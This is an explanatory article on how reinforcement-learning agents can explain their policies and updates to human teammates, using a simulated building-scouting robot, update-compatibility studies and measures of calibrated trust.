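# How a learning agent can explain itself to human teammates so that their trust stays calibrated

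## What is a learned policy, and what does a teammate need to know about it?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way to train an agent. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts how it chooses so that later actions score better. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation.

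People who work beside such an agent decide each time whether to act on its output or set it aside. They rely on a mental model, a working picture of what the agent can do and when it fails. If the agent keeps learning after they have formed that picture, its policy changes and the picture no longer matches it. Research on explaining learning agents is about what an agent should tell its teammates, and when, so that their trust keeps matching its abilities. The research draws on AI planning and on human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

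### A robot that scouts buildings

*Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues) describes a simulated military task that is small enough to work through by hand. A person and a robot have 10 minutes to search 15 buildings. The robot goes first. It carries a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera that can detect armed gunmen, and a microphone that can pick up suspicious conversations. After scanning a building, it declares the place safe or dangerous, and the person then decides whether to enter in protective gear. Putting the gear on and taking it off each take 20 seconds. If the person walks into a threat without it, they are injured and the team loses 3 minutes. The researchers fixed the robot's accuracy at 80%, so it misjudges 3 of the 15 buildings.

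Wearing gear every time would take 15 × 40 = 600 seconds, which is the whole allowance. The team therefore needs to know when gear is worth its price. Let *p* be the probability that a building holds a threat. Gear costs 40 seconds whatever is inside. Going in without it costs 180 seconds with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, or 180*p* seconds on average. Gear pays when

180*p* > 40, that is, when *p* > 40/180 ≈ 22%.

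If the chance of a threat is 33%, the building is probably safe, but entering without gear adds about 60 seconds on average, while putting on gear takes only 40. A robot that minimizes the average delay will therefore call many buildings dangerous that turn out to be safe. By "dangerous" it means that a threat is likely enough to justify spending 40 seconds on gear, so a teammate who counts each of these buildings as a mistake has misunderstood the robot.

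The 22% threshold is based only on time. If the team also considers an injury in itself as bad as losing another 180 seconds, the threshold drops to 40/360, or about 11%. The time lost to an injury can also change during a mission. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) used an earlier version of the task, in which gear took 60 seconds in all and an injury sent the team back to the start of the town. An injury there loses roughly the time the team has already spent, so gear saves time on average if the chance of injury is above 20% after five minutes, or above 10% after ten. The right choice depends on how far into the mission the team is as well as on the chance of injury, and a policy has to cover all of those situations.

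### The model behind the declarations

In the scouting task, the policy maps the robot's evidence to one of two declarations: the building is dangerous, or it is safe. Each declaration has a value, which is the total reward the robot can expect from that point on. If the teammate follows the robot's advice and only time counts, declaring a building dangerous has a value of −40 and declaring it safe has a value of −180*p*. The best policy picks the declaration with the higher value.

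The hard part is *p*, because the robot cannot look it up. Markov decision processes, the simplest models in RL, assume that the agent can reliably read the state of the world. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) describes the POMDP, which extends these models to agents with limited sensing. A POMDP has six parts, each with a counterpart in the scouting task.

| Part | What it holds | In the scouting task |
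|---|---|---|
| States | The facts about the world, hidden ones included | Which buildings hold a threat, the teammate's health, the time used |
| Actions | What the agent can do | Declare a building safe or dangerous |
| Transition odds | How likely each action is to lead to each next state | "Safe" over a real threat will probably end in an injury; "dangerous" probably will not |
| Observations | The readings the agent can receive | Chemicals or none, a gunman in the image or none, a suspicious or a friendly conversation |
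| Sensor accuracies | How likely each reading is in each state | The chance that the camera misses a gunman who is there |
| Rewards | How good each state is | Highest with every building searched; more for a healthy teammate; less as time passes |

From these parts the robot computes a belief, which in this setting is a technical term for the probabilities it assigns to the hidden facts. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that 6 of the 15 buildings hold gunmen, so that *p* is 40% before the scan. Suppose also that the camera never raises a false alarm, that the other sensors have no bearing on gunmen, and that the robot's model puts the camera's miss rate at 30%. The robot scans a building and the image shows nobody. The belief becomes

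(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.12 / 0.72 ≈ 17%.

That is below 22%, so the robot declares the building safe. If the miss rate in its model were 50% instead, with the same building, image and costs, the same calculation would give 0.20 / 0.80 = 25%, and the robot would declare the building dangerous.

The rewards affect the advice just as much. Wang and colleagues point out that if a designer lowers the weight on the teammate's health, the robot may let the teammate search risky places to finish sooner. A teammate who knew everything about the sensors could still misjudge such a robot. The designer also can't give the teammate a complete list of the robot's rules, because the robot does not work out its policy for every possible belief in advance. It starts from its current belief, simulates a limited number of steps ahead, and picks the declaration with the highest expected reward.

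### Two ways to learn

An agent can improve its policy by learning a better model of how the world works and planning with it, which is called model-based learning. In model-free learning, the agent learns the values of its actions directly from the rewards they bring, without using a model.

Suppose the camera in fact misses half of all gunmen. Over one mission, it detects three of the six. Twelve buildings look empty in its images, but three of them hold a gunman.

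A model-based robot compares the three misses with the 30% in its model and raises the figure. This example assumes that it goes all the way to 50%, though a cautious learner would not do so on six cases. The robot then plans again with the new figure and starts to declare buildings dangerous even when the image is empty. Wang and colleagues propose a similar approach for a later version of their robot, in which the model would include possible sensor failure and the robot's confidence in its vision system would fall after each missed threat. They add that model-based RL could in general update any part of the POMDP.

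A model-free robot keeps a running record of the time lost after each combination of camera reading and declaration. After an empty image, declaring "safe" led to a loss of 180 seconds three times out of twelve, an average of 45 seconds. Declaring "dangerous" takes 40 seconds, so this robot also switches to "dangerous", and from outside it looks the same as the model-based robot. But only the model-based robot stores an estimate of the camera's miss rate, so only it can tell a teammate that this estimate has changed. The model-free robot could truthfully report three injuries and a higher expected time loss for "safe", but anything it said about a faulty camera would be a guess that someone had added afterwards.

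With only the camera, either robot would now call every building dangerous. For the twelve buildings with an empty image, this advice loses less time, 480 seconds to gear instead of 540 seconds to injuries. A teammate who remembers the earlier robot may see the improved one as overly cautious.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard vocabulary for how people depend on machines comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on operators and automated systems. Lee and See define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, meaning what the person does with the agent's output. The person's beliefs about the agent shape their trust, trust shapes their intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances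 allow.

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because other factors also affect reliance. Operators may trust a system but leave it off because they are too busy to turn it on, or because turning it on takes more effort than the system saves. Their workload and confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it. A change in reliance is therefore weak evidence of a change in trust, and vice versa.

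Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, measured people's trust in the scouting robot with a questionnaire about its ability, benevolence and integrity. They separately recorded compliance, the share of the robot's recommendations that people followed. The ability items come closest to measuring trust in the narrow sense that matters most for this task, the belief that the robot will perform well.

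People can rely on a system too much or too little. Over-reliance, which Lee and See call misuse, following older usage, means depending on the system where that isn't warranted. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse means rejecting a capable system, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

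In the scouting task, trusting the robot too much or too little wastes time. Suppose the robot misses three of the six threats and gets everything else right. A teammate who follows every declaration puts on gear three times and suffers three injuries, which takes 120 + 540 = 660 seconds, and the mission fails. A teammate who ignores the robot and always wears gear spends 600 seconds putting it on and has no time left for the search itself. Following the robot on the twelve buildings where it is right and overruling it on the other three would mean putting on gear six times, which takes 240 seconds.

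That last teammate has calibrated trust. Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and distrust falls short of it. But a teammate who correctly believes "this robot is right four times in five" still doesn't know which three declarations to overrule. Lee and See use two more terms, resolution and specificity, for what this teammate's trust lacks. Resolution is how finely trust separates levels of capability. When it is poor, a large change in the machine's capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part or time. A teammate with high functional specificity relies on the chemical sensor and doubts the camera. With high temporal specificity, trust follows the system's capability from moment to moment.

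Temporal specificity is the hardest of these to achieve when the agent learns. If a robot's policy is fixed, every mission adds evidence about that same policy, so a person can rely on a slowly improving estimate of how good the robot is. Once the policy changes, some of that evidence is out of date.

### What the teammate needs to see

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done, such as being right about 12 buildings in 15. Process is how it works, which here means how the robot combines its readings and weighs gear against injury. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. A teammate who knows only the robot's record can't interpret a sudden run of errors, while one who knows about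 the camera can at least guess at the cause.

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model organizes this kind of list into three levels of information that an agent should show. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2014 and revised it in 2018. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen et al., 2018) describes both versions. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers predicted outcomes, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions. For the scouting robot, the declaration belongs to level 1, the sensor readings and the trade of 40 seconds against 180 to level 2, and the chance of injury without gear to level 3.

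The SAT levels mirror human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's well-known account of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. In her account, people first perceive the elements of a situation, then comprehend them, then project how they will change, and each step builds on the one before. The SAT levels, however, are independent, so a designer could show the chance of injury without the reasoning.

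The 2018 revision makes the model dynamic and two-way, so people pass information to the agent as well as receive it. Someone with a fresh intelligence report might tell a planning agent to drop a constraint that no longer matters. What the agent learns from experience about its own limits also changes its reasoning, which can then change its goals and plans. Chen and colleagues consider this version most relevant to agents that can learn from human input, or at least understand it. However, the model's three levels describe the current decision, and none is reserved for how the agent has changed since the last mission. Fallon and Blaha (2018) suggest more broadly, in *Improving automation transparency*, that existing transparency frameworks may not fully consider the difficulties that machine learning brings.

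When a teammate receives information also matters. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report, distinguishes display transparency, which gives the operator a real-time understanding of the system's actions, from explainability, which provides the logic and factors behind an action or recommendation afterward. The committee states as its opinion that people under time pressure will decide mainly on what the display shows them, and that explanations will mostly improve their mental models for the next occasion. At the door of a building, a teammate has time for a declaration and perhaps a percentage, so the camera's record over the whole mission can wait for the debriefing.

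The committee also expects machine learning to make it considerably harder for people to keep an accurate mental model, but researchers disagree about the remedy. Some argue for displaying more information in real time, because operators' mental models will so often be out of date. Others reply that people in demanding military settings have no attention to spare for it and must rely instead on briefings beforehand and reviews afterwards. The National Academies list this as an open research question.

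An agent can explain its behaviour or its learning. A behaviour explanation describes what the current policy does, or why it chose an action. For example, the robot with the revised camera miss rate might say, "I think the café is dangerous, because my camera shows nobody but misses half of all gunmen, which leaves a 25% chance of a threat." A learning explanation describes what changed in the agent, which experience caused the change, and what the agent will now do differently. The same robot might say, "My camera missed three gunmen on the last mission, so I have raised its miss rate from 30% to 50%, and I will now call some buildings dangerous that I would have called safe before."

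## Why can an agent that changes its own model lose a teammate's trust?

An agent can lose a teammate's trust when its performance changes, even if it improves. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed a machine's accuracy partway through a task and recorded how people responded. Few of those machines learned in front of their users, so the results may not fully apply to learning agents.

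### When the mental model goes out of date

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. Its developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors, so she may still trust the system on elderly patients and make the wrong decision for some of them.

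Telling a teammate the system's new accuracy would not help her much, because the figure doesn't show where the system fails. A learning agent can put its teammate in the same position by changing its own model, even if no developer releases a new version.

The same update can make a person trust an agent too little or too much, depending on whether they notice what got worse. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who specializes in facial moles and uses a system to tell which moles are cancerous. An update raises the system's overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers it to 60% on faces. If the doctor notices the drop, she may start to mistrust all the system's predictions and miss out on the improvement. If she doesn't, she keeps following advice that has become worse.

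An agent can also become harder to predict as it improves. Suppose the scouting robot used to miss gunmen in every dark building, so its teammate always wore gear in the dark. After more training, it misses them only in dark buildings that also have several floors and a cluttered entrance. The teammate now has three conditions to learn instead of one, and fewer errors to learn them from. The full version of *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) reports that people learned an AI system's errors more easily when the errors depended on fewer features and did not occur at random.

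The teammate in this example can at least keep her old rule. Wearing gear in every dark building now wastes some time, but it still protects her. She would be in more danger if the robot had started to miss gunmen in well-lit buildings.

### Update compatibility

Bansal and colleagues have a measure for this difference. They took the idea from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if the new version still works with older software. For an AI system, the compatibility of an update is

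compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right).

An update scores 1 if it adds no new errors and 0 if it fails on everything the old version got right.

Suppose an old agent is right on 80 cases out of 100. Its replacement is right on 90, but wrong on 10 of the 80 that the old agent got right.

| | New agent right | New agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
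| Old agent right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old agent wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The compatibility of this update is 70/80 = 0.875. Suppose a teammate had learned exactly when to rely on the old agent. She followed it in those 80 cases and handled the other 20 herself, so she never acted on a wrong answer from it. If she does the same with the new agent, she meets 10 new errors. She doesn't benefit from its 20 new successes, because they all fall in cases where she ignores it. Although the agent's accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, it is now wrong in one in eight of the cases where she relies on it, up from none.

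Another teammate, who had relied on the agent in only 60 of the 80 cases, would meet none of the new errors if they all fell in the other 20. Bansal and colleagues call such an update locally compatible with that person's mental model. They call an update globally compatible if it adds no new errors anywhere. Such an update is safe for every user, but they consider it hard to achieve in practice.

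### A more accurate agent and a worse team

To measure the effect on people, Bansal and colleagues built a web game in which a player and an AI system called Marvin check 150 objects for defects. Marvin recommends a label for each object. The player can accept it, which earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and costs 16 cents if Marvin is wrong, or choose "compute", which always gives the correct answer but earns nothing. The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so players couldn't learn to inspect the objects unaided. They could learn only which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, for example those that were both blue and square.

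Marvin began with an accuracy of 80%. Accepting every recommendation would then earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average, so players had to learn the pattern of errors to earn anything. Halfway through the game, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%, with one of three effects on its errors:

- **Same errors.** The pattern stayed as it was.
- **Compatible update.** The pattern became narrower, for instance from blue squares to small blue squares, so there were no new errors.
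- **Incompatible update.** The new pattern included objects that Marvin used to get right.

The compatible update improved teams' results. The incompatible update made Marvin more accurate, but teams that received it did worse than teams whose Marvin had never changed, because players had to learn its errors again.

Under the game's payoffs, the teammate in the 100-case example earns 320 cents by accepting the old agent's 80 correct answers. If she keeps her habits with the new agent, she accepts 70 correct answers and 10 wrong ones and earns 280 − 160 = 120 cents. If she accepted everything, she would earn 360 − 160 = 200 cents. She does better than before only if she learns the new pattern, which would earn her 360 cents.

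These payoffs also made it hard for an incompatible update to help. A player who already knew all of Marvin's errors could expect to gain at most about 15 cents from the update over the remaining 75 objects, while a single wrong acceptance cost 16 cents. The experiment shows that a more accurate agent can make a team perform worse. How often this happens elsewhere will depend on how serious an error is and how much time the team has to relearn the agent's errors. Because the result concerns what players did and earned, it is evidence more about reliance than about trust as questionnaires measure it.

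### Training an agent to avoid new errors

Ordinary training doesn't ensure that a new version of a model is compatible with the old one. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, on 200 examples and then trained new versions on 5,000. The classifiers predicted repeat offending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. Compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. It was lowest for a simple statistical classifier that predicted deaths. The new version scored 0.77, up from 0.68, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfection gets 1, but it got 60% of the cases that the old version had got right wrong. A neural network on the same task improved more, from 0.71 to 0.84, but failed on only 24% of the cases its old version had got right. The size of an improvement is therefore a poor guide to how much it will disrupt users.

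The cause lies in what the training minimizes. Each case contributes a loss, *L*, which grows as the classifier assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. The old version does not appear anywhere in this calculation, so an error on a case it got right counts the same as any other error. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty that they call dissonance:

new loss = *L* + λ*D*,

where *D* equals *L* if the old version got the case right and 0 if it did not. In effect, the old version's successes count 1 + λ times and its failures count once. With λ = 1, a new error weighs twice as much as an old error that the update fails to fix.

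A higher λ usually lowers accuracy, because training then puts less weight on fixing the old version's failures. In the three tasks, developers could gain some compatibility without losing much accuracy, but they lost more as they approached full compatibility. The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities. This worked less well, since the new version also learned the old one's mistakes and poorly calibrated confidence.

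A developer could instead explain the changes to users. Bansal and colleagues point out that updates may come too often to keep retraining experts, that one update can change many cases, and that it is often impossible to summarize the changes understandably. They see explaining changes and limiting new errors as complementary, since an update with fewer new errors leaves users less to relearn.

Martinez and colleagues tried to reduce the drop in accuracy by personalizing the update. A doctor who sees only faces doesn't need the system to keep getting the same cases right on backs and arms. Their version of the loss function therefore gives separate weights to four sets of cases: everyone's cases, one user's past cases, and the cases within each that the old version got right. They tried eight personalized combinations of weights and picked the best one for each user on data held back from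 training.

In one test, the system predicted whether students would answer a question correctly at the first attempt. The researchers scored each method by the accuracy it kept across the whole range of compatibility. Personalization raised this score by about 20% on average, but one of the ten users gained over 300%, while three did slightly worse than with the general method. Users gained more when their cases differed more from everyone else's. The method also needs a user's future cases to resemble their past ones, which is doubtful for a team that keeps moving to new places. All the tests used recorded data, so they could not measure whether anyone's trust would have changed.

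### From classifiers to policies

These compatibility studies used classifiers, so applying their findings to RL policies is an inference. A classifier handles each case separately, whereas a policy's actions affect which situations come next. One new error can therefore lead the team into a situation that neither the old agent nor the teammate has encountered.

It is also less clear what counts as right. Before the scouting robot raised the miss rate it assumed for its camera, it was right about 12 of the 15 buildings. Afterward it called them all dangerous and was right about only the six with a threat. It had already been right about three of those six, so the compatibility of the update is 3/12 = 0.25. That score is very low, yet following the new advice loses less time than following the old. A designer measuring a policy's compatibility must first decide whether "right" means matching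 what is in the building or making the best choice given the evidence.

The basic problem does carry over, because it comes from the teammate's habits. A person who has learned when to follow an agent can misjudge it after any change in where it fails, whatever kind of program chooses its actions.

### Errors made while learning

RL agents also make errors because they have to explore, which means trying actions they do not currently rate best. Otherwise, they might never discover that one of those actions is better. If the scouting robot explored in one building out of ten, it would make about three experimental declarations every two missions. Some of these would send the teammate without gear into a building that the robot's own model rated as dangerous, and she would have no way to tell whether the robot was experimenting or malfunctioning.

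An agent can also change its model too much on too little evidence. Suppose that the camera really does miss 30% of gunmen, as the robot's model assumes. By chance, it will miss three or more out of six in about a quarter of missions. If the robot then raised the miss rate to 50%, it would call every building with an empty image dangerous. Gear would add 40 seconds per building, whereas declaring those buildings safe would have added 30 seconds on average. After a luckier mission, the robot might switch back, so the teammate would see its advice change twice even though the camera had stayed the same.

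A robot that gave weight to its earlier experience would change its estimates less. Suppose the original 30% came from 20 earlier gunmen, six of whom the camera missed. Three misses out of six more would bring the total to nine out of 26, or 35%. The chance of a threat behind an empty image would rise only from 17% to 19%, and the advice would stay the same. But the robot would also respond more slowly if the camera really had broken.

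An agent that learns on the job tends to make most of these errors near the start, when it has the least experience. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) varied when a robot's reliability dropped as participants worked with it through difficult scenarios that forced them to use its autonomy. The drops affected participants' trust, their assessments of their own performance, and how often and when they switched between levels of autonomy. Early drops led to different behaviour than drops in the middle or near the end.

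In a follow-up experiment, the group measured trust during the run as well as afterwards. Early drops in the robot's performance reduced trust, but the usual questionnaire at the end of the run did not show this loss. A team that asks for ratings only at the debriefing could therefore miss the period when a learning agent did the most damage to trust. Trust was also slow to change. Desai and colleagues found that it was more closely tied to participants' own actions than to the robot's performance, so even a well-timed improvement may have a limited effect.

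### Improvement that nobody sees

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested whether people trust a machine more as it gets better. Participants saw a pattern of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and had to say which colour covered more of it. The split was 51 to 49, so the task was hard, and an automated aid recommended an answer each time. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for 53 people and fell from 100% to 50% for another 45. Everyone rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100 after every ten trials.

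In the group whose aid improved, trust fell steadily, even though the aid became perfect. The participants' accuracy on the task rose, which suggests that they used at least some of the aid's advice. In a second experiment, 49 new participants started with an aid that was right 70% of the time and reached 100% in the fourth block. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off.

The poor start may have done lasting damage, or participants may not have noticed the improvement. The researchers had warned them that accuracy might vary but never told them whether they or the aid had been right. In a blog post about the study, *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse*, the researchers say this contributed to the result, because anyone who wasn't checking the aid wouldn't have known it was improving. But the lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the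 people who started at 70% got no feedback either and their trust still rose. In both experiments, trust followed the aid's reliability more closely when people were more confident in their own ability. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that these participants may have felt better able to judge the aid.

A teammate's own habits can also hide a learning agent's improvements from her. If she always wears gear in warehouses because the robot used to fail there, its better judgement about warehouses makes no difference to what happens to her. In the 100-case example, she ignored the agent in all 20 cases where it had improved. Errors are harder to miss because she encounters them when she relies on the agent. Rittenberg and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, note that failures reduce trust faster than successes restore it.

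### Trust that carries over to a worse version

The same slowness can leave trust too high. In the colour task, people who began with a perfect aid trusted it slightly more as the first block went on. When its reliability declined, their trust fell only after a delay. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of data from an earlier experiment, notes that a person who has seen an AI system do well may carry higher expectations into a later task, even a quite different one.

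Expectations don't always persist like this. *Out of sync* (2026) describes students who worked for five weeks with an AI teammate that took either a challenging or a supportive role. Their ratings of its helpfulness followed its behaviour from session to session rather than how much they had trusted AI beforehand. For this reason, the study recommends that designers document changes to such an agent's configuration. However, students can easily see whether a teammate was helpful in a discussion, while a change in where a policy fails may go unnoticed until someone encounters a new failure.

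*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people can recognize a harmful update, using real RL policies. The 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected its moves. The system then picked the policy that best matched their corrections from a set the researchers had trained in advance. After each of five rounds, most participants saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. A control group was told only that the agent had been updated, and got the new policy automatically. In that group, about a third of the updates failed to improve the agent's average score across 18 boards.

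The researchers had told participants that updates could make the agent worse. Even so, participants chose the better policy in only 42.0% of harmful updates, less often than chance, when they compared the two policies on the board where they had given their corrections. They chose correctly in 72.7% when the comparison used a board where the policies' scores differed most.

Solomon and colleagues attribute the poor result to people's tendency to assume that an update is an improvement. The choice of board probably contributed too. In the control group, updates improved the agent on the corrected board 74% of the time, but only 65% on average across all the boards. Participants who saw only that board therefore saw a sample that favored the updates, as would a teammate who watches a robot rehearse the mission it has just learned from. Choosing a more revealing test requires a way to score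 the old and new policies in many situations, which was simple on this grid because the researchers had defined the rewards.

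## How can calibrated trust be told apart from merely higher trust?

An explanation can make people trust an agent more without helping them notice when it is wrong. To tell whether trust is better calibrated, researchers need to compare what people believe or do with what the agent gets right. Some common measures leave out this comparison.

### Fifteen recommendations

Suppose an agent makes 15 recommendations and 12 of them are right. A teammate chooses between two options each time, so overruling the agent gives the right decision exactly when its recommendation is wrong.

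| Teammate | Compliance | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 12 at random | 80% | 9.6 of 12 | 2.4 of 3 | 10.2 |
| Follows all 15 | 100% | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 12 |
| Follows only the right 12 | 80% | 12 of 12 | 0 of 3 | 15 |

On average, the random follower makes 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 correct decisions by following right advice and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 by overruling wrong advice, or 10.2 in all. Her compliance equals the agent's reliability, but she can't tell good advice from bad and would do better to follow every recommendation. Compliance that equals reliability doesn't prove calibration, because teammates who follow exactly 12 recommendations can make as few as 9 correct decisions or as many as 15, depending on which 12 they follow.

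Counting acceptance of right and wrong advice separately is more informative. The random follower accepts 80% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, so she isn't distinguishing between them, and neither is the teammate who accepts everything. An explanation that persuaded the random follower to accept everything would raise her score from 10.2 to 12 even though she would follow every wrong recommendation, so a better score alone doesn't prove calibration either.

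Separate counts need a lot of data. With only three wrong recommendations, each decision accounts for 33 percentage points of the rate at which wrong advice is followed. The counts also don't show why someone overruled the agent. A teammate who sees a gunman through the window can overrule the scouting robot without knowing anything about its camera. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem in their defect-checking game by making it impossible for players to judge the objects unaided.

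### Questionnaires and tests of understanding

A trust questionnaire can record attitudes that behaviour hides, such as the doubts of someone who has to use a system. But a single rating at the end of a task doesn't show which recommendations the person trusted. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested rules, pictures and text as explanations of a program that searches for good settings by trial, and all three raised scores on a trust questionnaire. Those scores would also have risen if people had come to trust the program's mistakes more.

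*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that ratings of this kind are not enough to evaluate explanations of RL agents, and recommends testing what people can do with an explanation. One test asks people to predict the agent's next action, which researchers can check directly against the policy. But people may guess correctly when there are few actions to choose from, and a single action reveals little about a task that takes hundreds. The test also doesn't work if the explanation already mentions the action. Other tests ask people to pick the agent's goal from a list, or to say what would have to change in a situation for the agent to act differently.

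A person can predict what a robot will do without knowing whether the robot is right. Someone who knows that the scouting robot calls a building safe whenever its sensors find nothing could predict its declarations perfectly and still walk into an ambush.

Asking people to diagnose a fault comes closer to testing what they need to know. If the robot's camera can't detect gunmen, a researcher can ask which sensor is faulty. A teammate who knows the answer has a reason to doubt some "safe" declarations and not others. She may still be unable to act on that knowledge, because the broken camera shows no gunman whether or not one is inside. She might also forget about the camera when hurried, so researchers need to check her decisions as well.

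### Reward lost through misplaced reliance

Some mistakes cost more than others, as an injury costs the scouting team more than unnecessary gear does. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose a measure that takes these costs into account. They treat trust as behaviour and define the trust calibration distance over a past series of decisions as

*T* = |*G* − *g*|,

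where *G* is the total reward the team would have earned by making the best decision every time, and *g* is the total it actually earned. A distance of 0 means perfect calibration. With one point for each correct decision in the 15-recommendation example, *T* is 4.8 for the random follower, 3 for the teammate who follows everything and 0 for the one who follows only the right advice.

The teammate who follows everything scores better than the random follower, although neither can tell when the agent is wrong. The same problem appears in the medical data that Henrique and Santos analysed. Endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from videos, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. Each correct diagnosis earned a point and each wrong one lost a point. Over 8,619 diagnoses, the endoscopists' final answers had a *T* of 2,640, and the AI system's own answers had a *T* of 2,316. By this measure,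 a doctor who automatically accepted all the advice would have been better calibrated than the real endoscopists.

*T* also includes cases where the doctor's first diagnosis and the AI system's were both wrong, so choosing between them couldn't have helped. It is therefore a good measure of the harm from a team's mistakes, but readers also need the separate counts of right and wrong advice to tell whether misplaced trust caused those mistakes.

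Henrique and Santos also built an indicator that advises when to trust each opinion. It uses a contextual bandit, a program that learns from rewards which option to pick in each situation, in tasks where its choice doesn't affect the next situation. The program estimates the best answer from the details of the case and everyone's opinions, then marks opinions that differ from its estimate as ones to distrust. The most successful of three versions would have reduced *T* in the endoscopy data to about 761, while another would have done worse than the doctors working alone. These results are calculations from recorded decisions, so they don't show how doctors would respond to the indicator. The method also assumes that the program learns the outcome of each decision immediately and accurately.

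### Explanations that excuse errors

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain. After seeing the aid make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Telling them why the aid might err raised their trust and reliance, even when that trust was unwarranted.

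*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) describes this result more favourably, citing the faster recovery of trust after a failure as evidence that information about errors helped people calibrate their trust. But faster recovery is an improvement only if the aid is good enough to justify the recovered trust.

An explanation calibrates trust, rather than just raising it, when it helps people predict the agent's errors. If a scouting robot says, "My camera sometimes misses people," its teammate has a reason to forgive it but can't recognize its next mistake. If it says, "My camera misses people in dark buildings," she knows where to wear protective gear. A trust questionnaire could show the same increase after either explanation. Counting separately how often she follows right and wrong advice could show the difference.

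### Explanations with no content

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether explanations need any content to raise trust. They took the idea from an experiment in which a person asked to go ahead of others at a library copy machine. When the request was small, 60% of those waiting agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if they heard that the person was in a rush, and 93% if they heard only that the person had to make copies.

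Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a mock-up of a meal-planning app. One group got no explanations. Another got placebic (empty) ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." A third group saw how the app calculated calories and nutrients, and its level of certainty about a meal.

| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
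|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Participants were planning meals for someone who disliked salad, so both kinds of explanation may have affected choices as well as ratings (third row). The groups were too small for statistical tests, all the participants had a background in IT, and a poor choice of lunch had no serious consequences. The study also can't show that anyone trusted the app too much, because the salad was neither a right nor a wrong choice. Eiband and colleagues recommend that future studies compare real explanations with empty ones, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of being given a reason.

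A performance test can make that comparison more useful. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that in earlier work on chess puzzles by the same researchers, people did better on tests after explanations they could act on than after empty ones.

Empty explanations don't always raise trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI system's prediction when it came with a bogus explanation. Similarly, in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised people's reported trust in a text classifier. They lowered it for the most accurate version and made no difference for a very poor one.

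A fall in trust is no better evidence of calibration than a rise, because explanations can also make people underestimate a good system. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested agents that plan from explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, and found that full explanations reduced trust in a trustworthy system compared with no explanation.

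### Telling people about a model's limitations

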